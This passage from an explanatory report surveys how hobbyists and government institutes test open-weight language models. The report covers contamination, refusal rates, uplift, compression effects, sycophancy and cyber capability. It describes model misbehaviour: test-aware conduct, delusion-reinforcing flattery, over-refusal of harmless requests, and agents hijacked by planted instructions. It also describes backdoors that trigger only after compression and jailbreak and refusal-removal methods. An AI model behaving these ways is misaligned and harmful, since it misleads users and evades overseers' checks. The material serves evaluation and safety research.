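Both had a point, since keeping test questions private prevents anyone from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Outsiders found the mistakes in MMLU because they could read it, and Luxia's makers could explain their model's higher score because the scoring software was public. If the questions and answers had been private, only the person running the test could have found such faults, and that person might have had no reason to look. Outsiders also can't tell whether a private test's questions happen to suit one developer's models.

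Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise with GSM1k. They published 50 sample problems and their evaluation code, kept the other problems private, and promised to release everything by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Readers could judge the style of the questions immediately and check the rest later. A tester who does this should also publish a checksum of the full set at the start, so readers can confirm that nobody changed the questions before release. Paying GSM1k's writers and checkers cost about $180,000, so a hobbyist would have to work on a much smaller scale.

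To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their private questions to the companies that ran the models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few extra problems in case of a leak. Hobbyists who have downloaded a model's weights can avoid this risk by running the test offline.

A participant in rishiraj's thread suggested that benchmark authors publish one set of questions and keep a second set permanently private. If they divide the questions at random, a gap between a model's scores on the two sets can't come from a systematic difference in difficulty, which is the main doubt about newly written questions. But for a model that gets about 70% right, each set would need about 650 questions for a five-point gap to be statistically significant.

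Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this takes constant maintenance, and that a benchmark that is clean today may be in tomorrow's web crawl. Models that people have already downloaded aren't affected by later leaks. A model file saved in March can't contain a question first written in April, so anyone who keeps old files can always test them on questions they haven't seen. Comparing scores from different months is harder, because it requires running some of the same models on both sets of questions.

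A second tester could check private questions without making them public. DontPlanToEnd, for example, could give the UGI questions to someone with no stake in the ranking, who would look for bad questions, rerun a few models and grade the answers independently. This would catch scoring errors and biased questions, but one more person could leak them. The second tester could instead write a new set from the same description of topics and difficulty, so neither tester would have to share their questions. If the models ranked differently on the two sets, readers would learn how much the ranking depended on one person's choice of questions.

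## Safety properties the tests leave out

A second tester could make the UGI Leaderboard more accurate, but the leaderboard would still measure what its users care about, which is how rarely a model hinders them. A refusal counts against a model in the W/10 score, even when a misuse test would count the same refusal as a success.

The two kinds of test can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, and both can be right. Reversing the W/10 ranking to find the models least open to misuse would put a model that refuses everything at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a ranking that avoids this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and giving refusals more weight. Suppose refusals counted for 60% of the score and answers for 40%. A model that made the right choice nine times in ten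 on both kinds of request would score 90, and one that refused everything would score 60. A model that answered everything would score 40, though it would rank highest of the three on W/10.

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The company runs open-weight models locally, without the filters a hosting service might add, so the results should resemble what a home user gets from the same weights. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, where the right answer is often a matter of judgment, and privacy, where the right answer depends on context. The company plans to add deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

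### Willingness and danger

A model that goes along with a dangerous request may still be no use to an attacker. Its answer may be wrong, too vague to act on, or no better than what a search engine finds. Researchers call the difference that a model makes uplift. In its simplest form,

uplift = P(success with the model and public sources) − P(success with public sources alone)

A small model that readily makes up false answers has a high W/10, but its uplift is near zero, or below zero if the answers mislead somebody. A knowledgeable model that refuses nine requests in ten has a low W/10, but the answers it does give may be a real help. The main UGI score comes a little closer to measuring danger because it rewards correct answers, but it doesn't compare them with what the user could have looked up.

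In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tried to measure both willingness and uplift in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts were single questions with no follow-up, and they covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some stated a harmless one such as research, and others gave no purpose. For comparison, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time.

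The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of replies, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Unusually, these replies score badly on both tests, on W/10 because of the warning and on the misuse test because of the answer.

Of all replies, 43% were not full refusals, and around a third gave real help beyond what a search would have provided. A test that counted every reply other than a full refusal as dangerous would have overstated the problem by about ten percentage points.

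Changing only the stated purpose, from openly harmful to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. DontPlanToEnd had worried that the wording of a system prompt would decide the UGI ranking, and a ranking of misuse evidently has the same weakness. Two uncensored versions in the sample, both made by community members, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among ordinary models, the safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open, so open weights did not determine the result.

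With about 90 replies per model, each refusal rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the order of models with similar rates could easily be due to chance. The effect of the stated purpose is too large to be explained that way. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because a real user could rephrase a question or ask again. This is reasonable for how often a model can be brought to answer, but less clear for uplift (how much the answers would help an attacker), because the pilot graded text, and an attacker would still need the skill and materials to use it.

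Many members of r/LocalLLaMA would doubt that such results matter. In the threads Lee and colleagues read, members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a filtered model to a dull knife. They wanted to set their own standards, often for harmless purposes such as writing horror stories. They saw little risk in letting people modify models freely, because bad actors would exist whether or not the models were available. Some suspected that companies were using safety as an excuse for regulation that would protect them from competition.

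The complaint about filters has some merit, since models do refuse harmless requests, which is why tests such as OR-Bench exist. The argument about bad actors is weaker because it concerns how many people want to do harm, not uplift, which is how much more they can do with a model's help. If models were no more help than a search engine, the members would have a good case for ignoring willingness as a danger sign. The pilot suggests that models sometimes do help more, though it is one organization's first attempt to measure this.

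### What developers write about risks

A willingness score might matter less if each model came with an account of its dangers. Hugging Face gives developers a template for a model's page, with one section for evaluations and another for bias, risks and limitations. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, AIES 2025) used data from June 2024 to count how many developers fill in these sections.

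Of 456,545 projects that seemed ready to use, 15.9% had an evaluation and 2.2% described risks. These figures exclude placeholder text left in templates. Individuals contributed about 88% of the projects, usually without outside contributions, and the risk section is hard for one person to write. Hugging Face's own research found that people considered it the longest and most difficult part of the page.

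The researchers then statistically compared 7,092 projects that had published their training data and enough other information. Those that reported an evaluation had 149.2% higher odds of also describing risks. For a project with the average 7.9% chance of describing risks, this would raise the chance to about 17.5%.

Competition seemed to have the opposite effect. Of these projects, 789 had entered the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and 8.7% of those described risks. Each additional standard deviation in a model's leaderboard score lowered the odds of describing risks by 53.4%, after adjustment for factors such as model size and team size. A project with an 8.7% chance of describing risks would have about a 4.3% chance if its model's score were one standard deviation higher.

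The direction of this result is probably right for these 789 models, but its size is uncertain. Only about 69 of the models came with any description of risks, and the effects of some two dozen factors were estimated from those few cases. The sample also left out most of the leaderboard's 7,173 fully tested models, largely because their developers had not released training data. The correlation doesn't prove that competing makes people careless, because the people who climb leaderboards may already have had little interest in writing about risks.

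Whoever filled in a risk section thought risks were worth mentioning, but may not have tested for them. Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge whether the descriptions were adequate. An uploader can copy a paragraph from the parent model's page, even if later training has made it untrue. A model with an empty section may still have been tested. But because 97.8% of projects have no risk description, a hobbyist who wants to know about a model's risks usually has to find another source or run a test.

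### What home testers seldom try

Expertise is the main obstacle to testing whether a model can help with serious weapons or cyberattacks. A tester has to know whether an answer is correct, and can't publish the questions and replies for others to check without spreading the information. Cost is less of an obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network in which a model attempts a 32-step attack. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 in computing for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, experts had to build the network, and the attack would take a human specialist about 20 hours.

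Deception is difficult to test because the tester has to know the truth and create a situation in which a model might conceal it, rather than just ask the model whether it is honest. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests alignment more broadly, using 904 scenarios across 24 leading models, and checks the machine scoring against human judges. The scenarios are public, so a hobbyist could run them on a downloaded model, but this would take much more work than trying a handful of favourite prompts.

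Models that did well on one behaviour in that study tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception. A short test of a few behaviours would reveal a good deal about the rest if this held for every model, but it may not hold for the models that hobbyists make. Removing a model's refusals deliberately changes one behaviour, and results from 24 ordinary models can't show how that affects its honesty.

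A model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. More questions of the same kind won't expose this, because the model can recognize those too. The problem is worse when hobbyists use famous prompts, such as Willison's pelican on a bicycle. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal activity and might find signs that it treats tests differently. Home tests usually use only the replies, the token probabilities or the stored weights, none of which would show this directly.

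When hobbyists test models as agents, they mostly score whether the agent finished the job. An agent can repair a program but delete somebody's files along the way, or obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in a document. A model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but never refused on ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop ways of exploiting software flaws. Those tasks lacked the openly malicious wording, and a leaderboard made up only of blunt questions would have classed the model as unwilling to help with cyberattacks.

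Privacy is one of the main reasons people run models at home. In the threads that Lee and colleagues studied, one member used a local model in therapy work so that patients' information would not leave the computer. Running a model locally protects what the user types, but the model may still output personal details from its training data. Testing properly for such leaks requires that data, which is rarely public.

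Bias is easier to investigate with public prompts, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose a model recommends men and women for a job at rates near 50% that differ by five percentage points. A tester would need about 1,600 independent prompts for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using pairs of prompts that differ only in the applicant's sex could reduce that number, but a few dozen pairs would still reveal only a large bias.

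Hugging Face has hosted leaderboards for some of these properties. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one that tested models for toxicity, stereotypes and leaks of private information, and another whose tests included leaks of confidential business information. The article credits the tests to Hugging Face's research and corporate partners, though anyone could submit an open model. Users could therefore get a result without building a test, but they relied on professionals to choose what to measure.

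### Hidden behaviour

A model can behave normally until it receives a rare input, such as a particular phrase, and then do something harmful. A good result in a divergence test doesn't rule this out. For example, localbench uses about 250,000 tokens of ordinary test material, and if the phrase isn't among them, the hidden behaviour doesn't affect the score.

A trigger would often be missing from the test text by chance alone. If it appeared on average once in a million tokens of ordinary text, the probability of finding it in 250,000 tokens would be 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. An attacker could bring this close to zero by choosing a phrase that nobody writes by accident.

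Even if the text did contain the trigger, averaging could hide the effect. Suppose it changed 20 tokens and produced a divergence of 10 nats at each, which is enormous. The mean over 250,000 tokens would rise by

20 × 10 ÷ 250,000 = 0.0008

This would have raised the mean for the 8-bit copy in the Apple test from 0.014 to 0.0148. The maximum is more sensitive to rare events, but it was already above 20 for every copy in that test, so a value of 10 would not have stood out.

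A more basic problem arises when the original model contains the hidden behaviour. A faithful compressed copy will behave the same way, so the divergence between the two will be close to zero even on the trigger, and a perfect result will mean only that compression has preserved the fault.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that a malicious developer can release a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once compressed to GGUF. They demonstrated this on three popular models and nine GGUF types. Between the full-precision and compressed versions, they report differences of 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into replies and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

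A respected uploader could convert such a model in good faith, so a good reputation and a matching checksum don't show that the file is safe. Tests of the original would miss the problem because it appears only after compression. Testing the compressed file gives a hobbyist a better chance of finding it, if the test covers that problem. Most coding benchmarks can miss insecure code because they check whether a program works, and insecure code often does.

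### How compression changes refusals

Compression can also change a model's refusals unintentionally. DontPlanToEnd had the impression that compression made little difference to willingness, which was probably right for the Q4_K_M copies on the early UGI Leaderboard. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which no Q4_K_M copy changed a model's refusal rate by more than three points. Some copies in other formats, including GGUF files of two or three bits, changed it by up to 57 points. A W/10 score from a Q8_0 copy may therefore be a poor guide for someone who can fit only a 2-bit copy on their computer.

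The direction of the change also varies between models, which averages can conceal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, across all the small models tested, the refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts was 18.6% before compression and 19.1% at four bits. But after compression, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 points more often, or 56 extra prompts, while Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points less often. These models are tiny, and larger ones may be steadier, but this shows why a result for one model shouldn't be applied to another, even in the same family.

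Compressing a model's KV cache can also change its refusals without altering the model file. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a conversation, and users can compress it to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Uncompressed cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
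| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |

Compressing Mistral-7B to three bits barely changed its overall refusal rate, which went from 63.1% to 63.5%, but it changed which requests the model refused. The model stopped refusing 17.1% of the requests it had originally refused, or about 56 of 328, and started refusing a similar number of others. Compression flips benchmark answers in the same way. At eight bits, the model stopped refusing only 2.7% of the requests it had originally refused, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of the change at three bits.

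The collapse at two bits doesn't necessarily mean that the models became helpful to attackers, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing when it stops making sense. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that, under one compression method, Gemma-7B gave invalid replies 99.8% of the time and unsafe replies 0% of the time. Judged by unsafe replies alone, it would appear to be the safest model in the table. Most of the other methods changed Gemma's share of safe replies by less than a percentage point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

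*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* also points out that none of the earlier audits compared compression with another equally large change to the weights, so they can't show whether rounding does particular damage to safety training or whether any error of that size would do as much. The distinction matters to people who design compression methods, but someone choosing a file only needs to know whether it still refuses what the original refused, and can find out by giving both the same requests.

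### Flattery, delusion and invented facts

Hobbyists have tested some safety properties. Samuel Paech, who created EQ-Bench, also made Spiral-Bench, which tests whether a model encourages a user's delusions. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, plays a trusting, easily influenced person who may drift into conspiracy theories or grand discoveries. The model under test replies for 20 turns in each of 30 conversations. GPT-5 grades every reply for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing, calming things down or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, dangerous advice or treating a delusion as true.

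The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports Spiral-Bench's 2025 launch scores, on a scale where 100 is safest. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. A willingness test probably wouldn't show this difference, because the fault is in how a model answers. An agreeable model that never lectures may do well on W/10.

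GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the best performers, so its grading may have been biased in its own favor. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The mostly Princeton-based team, which included Paech, adapted Spiral-Bench to compare ChatGPT-5 with the older ChatGPT-4o. Two research assistants graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded them separately. The human graders also found ChatGPT-5 less likely to flatter users and reinforce delusions, so its advantage did not come solely from GPT-5's grading.

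The two humans agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours. Each agreed more closely with the GPT-5 judge than with the other human. That may mean the judge applied the criteria consistently, but it also shows that people can disagree about whether the same reply is sycophantic.

Results also differed greatly between the API and the chat window. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Spiral-Bench uses the API, so it probably exaggerated the gap between the two models that most users would have noticed. A hobbyist who adds a character description or an unusual system prompt to an open model may likewise find that it behaves quite differently from how it did in the published test.

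Spiral-Bench also uses only one type of simulated user. *AI induced psychosis* (2025), an investigation on the Alignment Forum, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users, and concluded that the model was susceptible to the particular character Spiral-Bench uses. So although a low score is good evidence of a weakness, a high score doesn't show how the model would treat someone who is lonely, angry or grieving.

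Invented facts have had more attention. Hugging Face included TruthfulQA in the first Open LLM Leaderboard and also hosted a leaderboard for false statements that drew on 14 existing benchmarks. Techyon's *HalBench* describes a newer test of sycophancy and invented facts, which has grown from four leading models to 29 open ones. After feedback from the community, its developers removed more than 100 poor questions and adjusted the scoring. Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 did unusually well for their size.

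### What official evaluators tested

CAISI and UK AISI have the specialists and private tests that hobbyists lack, and they have examined several of the most capable open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers their joint testing of the model shortly before the planned release of its weights.

| Model | Evaluator | Subjects | Main result |
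| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | CAISI | Included software and cyberattacks | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | CAISI | Cyberattacks, software, science, mathematics | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General capabilities | About 8 months behind the leading models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | Capabilities, hijacking of agents, safeguards | Overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's |
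| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months behind closed models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyberattacks | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack |

Much of this work measures what a model can do if it tries, which a willingness score doesn't. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 got further, but not as far as the most capable US models, which reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. The government institute's sample of ten attempts is small, so the 95% Wilson interval for Kimi K3's success rate is wide, from about 2% to 40%. The network also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

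AISI and CAISI each tested GLM-5.2 and found its ability on cyber tasks comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, though in AISI's simulated networks it was closer to the older Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly affected either institute's practical cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but stopped refusing when the evaluators tried again. A leaderboard based on one attempt per question would have recorded those attempts as refusals.

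CAISI also tested whether planted instructions could take over an agent working with simulated emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. CAISI measured how often the model answered questions on sensitive biology and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate, so even this official test did not measure uplift.

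For its cyber questions, CAISI tried 30 well-known techniques for getting round a model's refusals and kept the most effective one for each model. The one it kept for GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the relevant detail in the replies. A technique can therefore make a model more compliant but less informative, and a W/10 score would record only the compliance.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out many of the versions that people run at home. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers in an 8-bit format, which it believed the developer also used. It reproduced two of the developer's benchmark scores to check that compression and settings had not damaged the model. The report includes no tests of 4-bit or 2-bit copies, or of versions with the refusals removed. CAISI acknowledges that people can remove the refusals, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily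 somebody could misuse the model.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports a test closer to that worst case, in which OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This is better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate because the test assumes that an attacker will modify the weights. However, it comes from the developer and applies to a model from 2025. GLM-5.2, whose weights are just as easy to modify, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released four months after that test.

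## Do these tests show that open weights allow independent checking?

OpenAI ran its worst-case test before it released gpt-oss, so at first the public had only the company's account of the result. After the release, anyone with enough computing power could try a similar test. Advocates of open release have presented this kind of outside checking as a safety benefit since at least 2023.

### What the advocates claim

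In 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* said that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Its 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face. Mozilla (2024) later told a US government consultation that openness supports independent scrutiny and regulatory oversight. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, and that open-source software had been more secure for the same reason.

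The consultation led to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. After 332 written comments and two public events, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It said published weights make it easier for neutral third parties to audit a model and check the developer's own safety tests. It called access to weights "necessary for most useful testing", though insufficient for the most thorough kind.

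Meta then became more hesitant. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg was now citing the risks of more advanced AI. A year later, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing some open models. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he wrote that widely used open-source systems had proven more secure because more people can find their flaws, harden the systems and easily upgrade to a fixed version.

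Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and improve it over time. It is the most widely backed recent statement of this view. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as companies that hobbyists depend on, such as Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth. Many signatories earn money from open models, so they have a commercial reason to make this argument.

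These statements tend to combine three claims: that outsiders can check a model, that they do check it, and that somebody then corrects the faults they find. A model could be open to checking without anyone ever examining it, and outsiders could examine it while its faults remain in every copy that people have already downloaded.

### Which checks need the weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what different kinds of access let auditors do. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, as with an ordinary API. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal activity, and gradients, which show how small changes to an input or weight would affect the output. Auditors with gradients can search systematically for inputs that make a model misbehave instead of guessing. A third kind, outside-the-box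 access, covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

Most of the checks that hobbyists and researchers run can be sorted in much the same way.

| Check | Possible through an API? | Needs weights? | Needs training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often a model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Quality of role-play and fiction | Yes | No | No |
| Flattery and encouragement of delusions | Yes | No | No |
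| Scores on old and new benchmark questions | Yes | No | No |
| KL divergence between a compressed copy and the original | No, because an API seldom returns full probabilities | Yes | No |
| Which older model a new one came from | Only indirect signs, such as how it splits text into tokens | Yes, for both models | No |
| How a model behaves after someone removes its refusals | Only if the company allows suitable fine-tuning | Yes | No |
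| Signs of hidden behaviour in a model's internal activity | No | Yes | No |
| Proof that test questions were in the training data | No, only grounds for suspicion | No, though they allow more tests | Yes |

Most of the popular rankings use the four checks that need only API access. DontPlanToEnd scores closed models alongside downloadable ones on the UGI Leaderboard, and Spiral-Bench and RP-Bench also include both. NTIA's statement that most useful testing needs the weights is therefore too strong if it covers this kind of work. It is more convincing for the deeper audits that Casper and colleagues have in mind, but hobbyists seldom attempt those.

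The table shows what is possible in principle, but the weights matter more in practice than it suggests. Nobody offers an API for most of the fine-tunes and merges on Hugging Face. RoleCall Studios left such models off PlotPoints for this reason, so anyone who wants to know how one behaves has to download it. A tester with the file can also be sure that no filter on a company's server is changing the replies.

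Hobbyists have developed the measurement of compressed copies further than any other check, and it does need the weights. But it supports the advocates' case less than it seems to, because strangers could not have made these copies if the developer had kept its model behind an API. For example, oobabooga's comparison of 87 copies of a Qwen model helps users avoid badly converted copies, but it is little help in checking Alibaba's claims about the original.

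Tracing a model's origin is a better example, because the weights let outsiders test a developer's own statement. Testers could compare Reflection 70B with two versions of Llama, and Sionic AI could discover its mistake about Solar Open, because all the models involved were free to download and nobody needed permission from the company under suspicion.

The final row shows the main gap, because testers can't determine from open weights alone whether a benchmark score comes from leaked questions. NTIA lists data and source code alongside weights as parts of any accountability system, but most developers who publish weights withhold their training data. The 2026 letter calls for government investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, but not for its signatories to publish their training data.

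### Many eyes

Zuckerberg's comparison with software relies on an older argument. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, each fault will be easy for someone to recognize. He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

The evidence from software is mixed. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Anyone could read the faulty code, and a large share of websites depended on it, but the flaw remained in released versions from 2012 until 2014. Few people were maintaining OpenSSL, and most of those who relied on it presumably assumed that somebody else had checked the code. Professional security researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently of each other.

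Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, looked for evidence of Linus's law in the kernel of one version of Linux. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a known vulnerability than files changed by fewer. A large number of contributors is therefore poor evidence that software is safe, though this result doesn't show that extra readers do harm. People who change a file may add faults as well as find them, and complicated files probably attract both more developers and more flaws.

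In March 2024, an informal measurement similar to hobbyists' tests of models exposed a back door that somebody had planted in xz, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test computer were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and found the back door before most systems received the affected version.

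Freund could trace the delay to its cause because programs consist of instructions that people can read, even when someone has disguised them. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no line that makes it flatter users or write insecure code. Researchers can sometimes connect a behaviour with patterns inside the model, but this takes special skills. Most outsiders look for faults by trying prompts, so the variety of prompts matters more than the number of people trying them.

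Suppose a fault appears in a share q of all prompts. With n different prompts chosen at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When a fault appears in one prompt in a thousand, a hundred testers with 30 prompts each have a 95% chance of triggering it if all 3,000 prompts are different. If they all use the same 30 prompts from a popular thread, the chance is 3%, the same as for one tester. A tester also has to recognize the fault, which is easy when a model writes gibberish and much harder when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

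### Who does the work

The variety of testing also depends on who has the time and equipment. One person writes the UGI questions, and one runs localbench. Yeyito, a volunteer, stopped running contamination tests because of the computing cost. On r/LocalLLaMA, most people in the busy threads comment only once.

There are far more models than these hobbyists can test. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on a company's computers, evaluated about 11,000 models in two years, equal to roughly half a percent of the more than 2 million the site hosted in 2025. That figure understates its coverage of language models, because the 2 million include other kinds, such as image generators, and many are copies or abandoned experiments. A model that few people use may also not need many testers. Still, a model picked at random from the site has probably never been independently tested.

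Users also move on quickly. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, cited by Lee and colleagues, describe them as nomadic, moving to each new model as it beats the last. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that the community put too much effort into training ever-larger models while tools and evaluation methods fell behind. Popular new models therefore get a burst of testing that is good at catching faults people notice in the first week, such as a broken template. A fault that appears only in long use, or takes months of careful work to establish, is more likely to go unreported.

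The largest models are difficult to test at home. The largest of ubergarm's copies of Kimi K2.6 would need more than 20 good consumer graphics cards just to hold the weights, and the smallest would need about ten. The smallest is so heavily compressed that a disappointing result from it would be weak evidence about the original. A tester can instead rent a server, or use somebody else's API without being certain which file is running.

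Home testing is cheap for people who bought suitable hardware for another reason. One member whom Lee and colleagues quote calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. But another calculated that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. This favours testers who are already enthusiasts and models that fit on their machines.

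Much of the unpaid work also goes into making models run. Lee and colleagues describe users finding bugs in inference software, making compressed copies and building benchmarks to fill gaps that developers left at release. They recommend that developers make new models work with popular programs from the first day and publish official benchmarks for compressed copies. That would free up volunteers' time, though they might well spend it on new applications instead of safety tests.

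Academic researchers have made more use of the weights for safety. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. They identified this direction by comparing the activity on harmful and harmless requests, and removing it made models stop refusing. Outsiders could not have done this through an API. The study showed that refusal training in the models they studied was easy to undo, which is the kind of weakness that advocates hope outsiders will expose.

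It also gave people a way to make uncensored models with few resources, and producers now publish hundreds of new ones a month. NTIA had warned that experiments with open weights can reveal new routes for misuse as well as help with defence. The method spread easily because it works on files anyone can download, while developers would have to build a better defence into models they had yet to train.

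Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to release under its own rules, with no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Outsiders with the weights can run the missing tests, and CAISI did test several DeepSeek models in 2025, so Transformer is too pessimistic in concluding that the public can only take the developers' word for it. But CAISI is a government body, so its work shows that open weights allow serious checks by outsiders, not that a crowd of volunteers would have done them.

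### From a report to a correction

Outsiders' reports do lead to corrections, most often when a model is working worse than it should. Soon after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, users noticed that GGUF copies made mistakes the original didn't, including in simple arithmetic. The cause was in llama.cpp's tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks and then divides each chunk into tokens. Llama 3 had learned to read long numbers in groups of up to three digits, but llama.cpp was using another model's rule for the cuts, so numbers could reach Llama 3 in unfamiliar groups.

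The llama.cpp developers fixed this within about two weeks of the release by adding a field to GGUF files that records which rule a model needs. Existing files lacked the field, so someone had to convert the model again to get the benefit. When a newer version of llama.cpp opened an old file, it warned that output quality would suffer and recommended making a new one.

GGUF could include such a field partly because of earlier complaints. According to Lee and colleagues, changes to llama.cpp's previous format, GGML, kept breaking people's files, and members of r/LocalLLaMA collectively backed GGUF as a more stable replacement. One experienced member also made a separate version of llama.cpp, KoboldCpp, to focus on stability. Users of open software can make such repairs themselves when the original developers have other priorities, whereas users of a closed API can only report the problem and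 wait.

In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han, the brothers who founded Unsloth, found faults in the official files for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The settings named the wrong token as the end of a reply, and the chat template could open a new reply when the software hadn't asked for one. The Hans published corrected copies, and Microsoft then adopted the corrections in its own release. The Hans were outsiders, but their company benefits from a reputation for this work, which fits the evidence from software that much of the useful checking comes from professionals.

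Public pressure has led to corrections of claims as well as files. Reflection's developers lowered several scores, IQuestLab reran its coding benchmark, and LMArena changed its rules after the dispute over Llama 4. Only some of these changes depended on open weights, since Meta's own announcement was enough to reveal the substitution.

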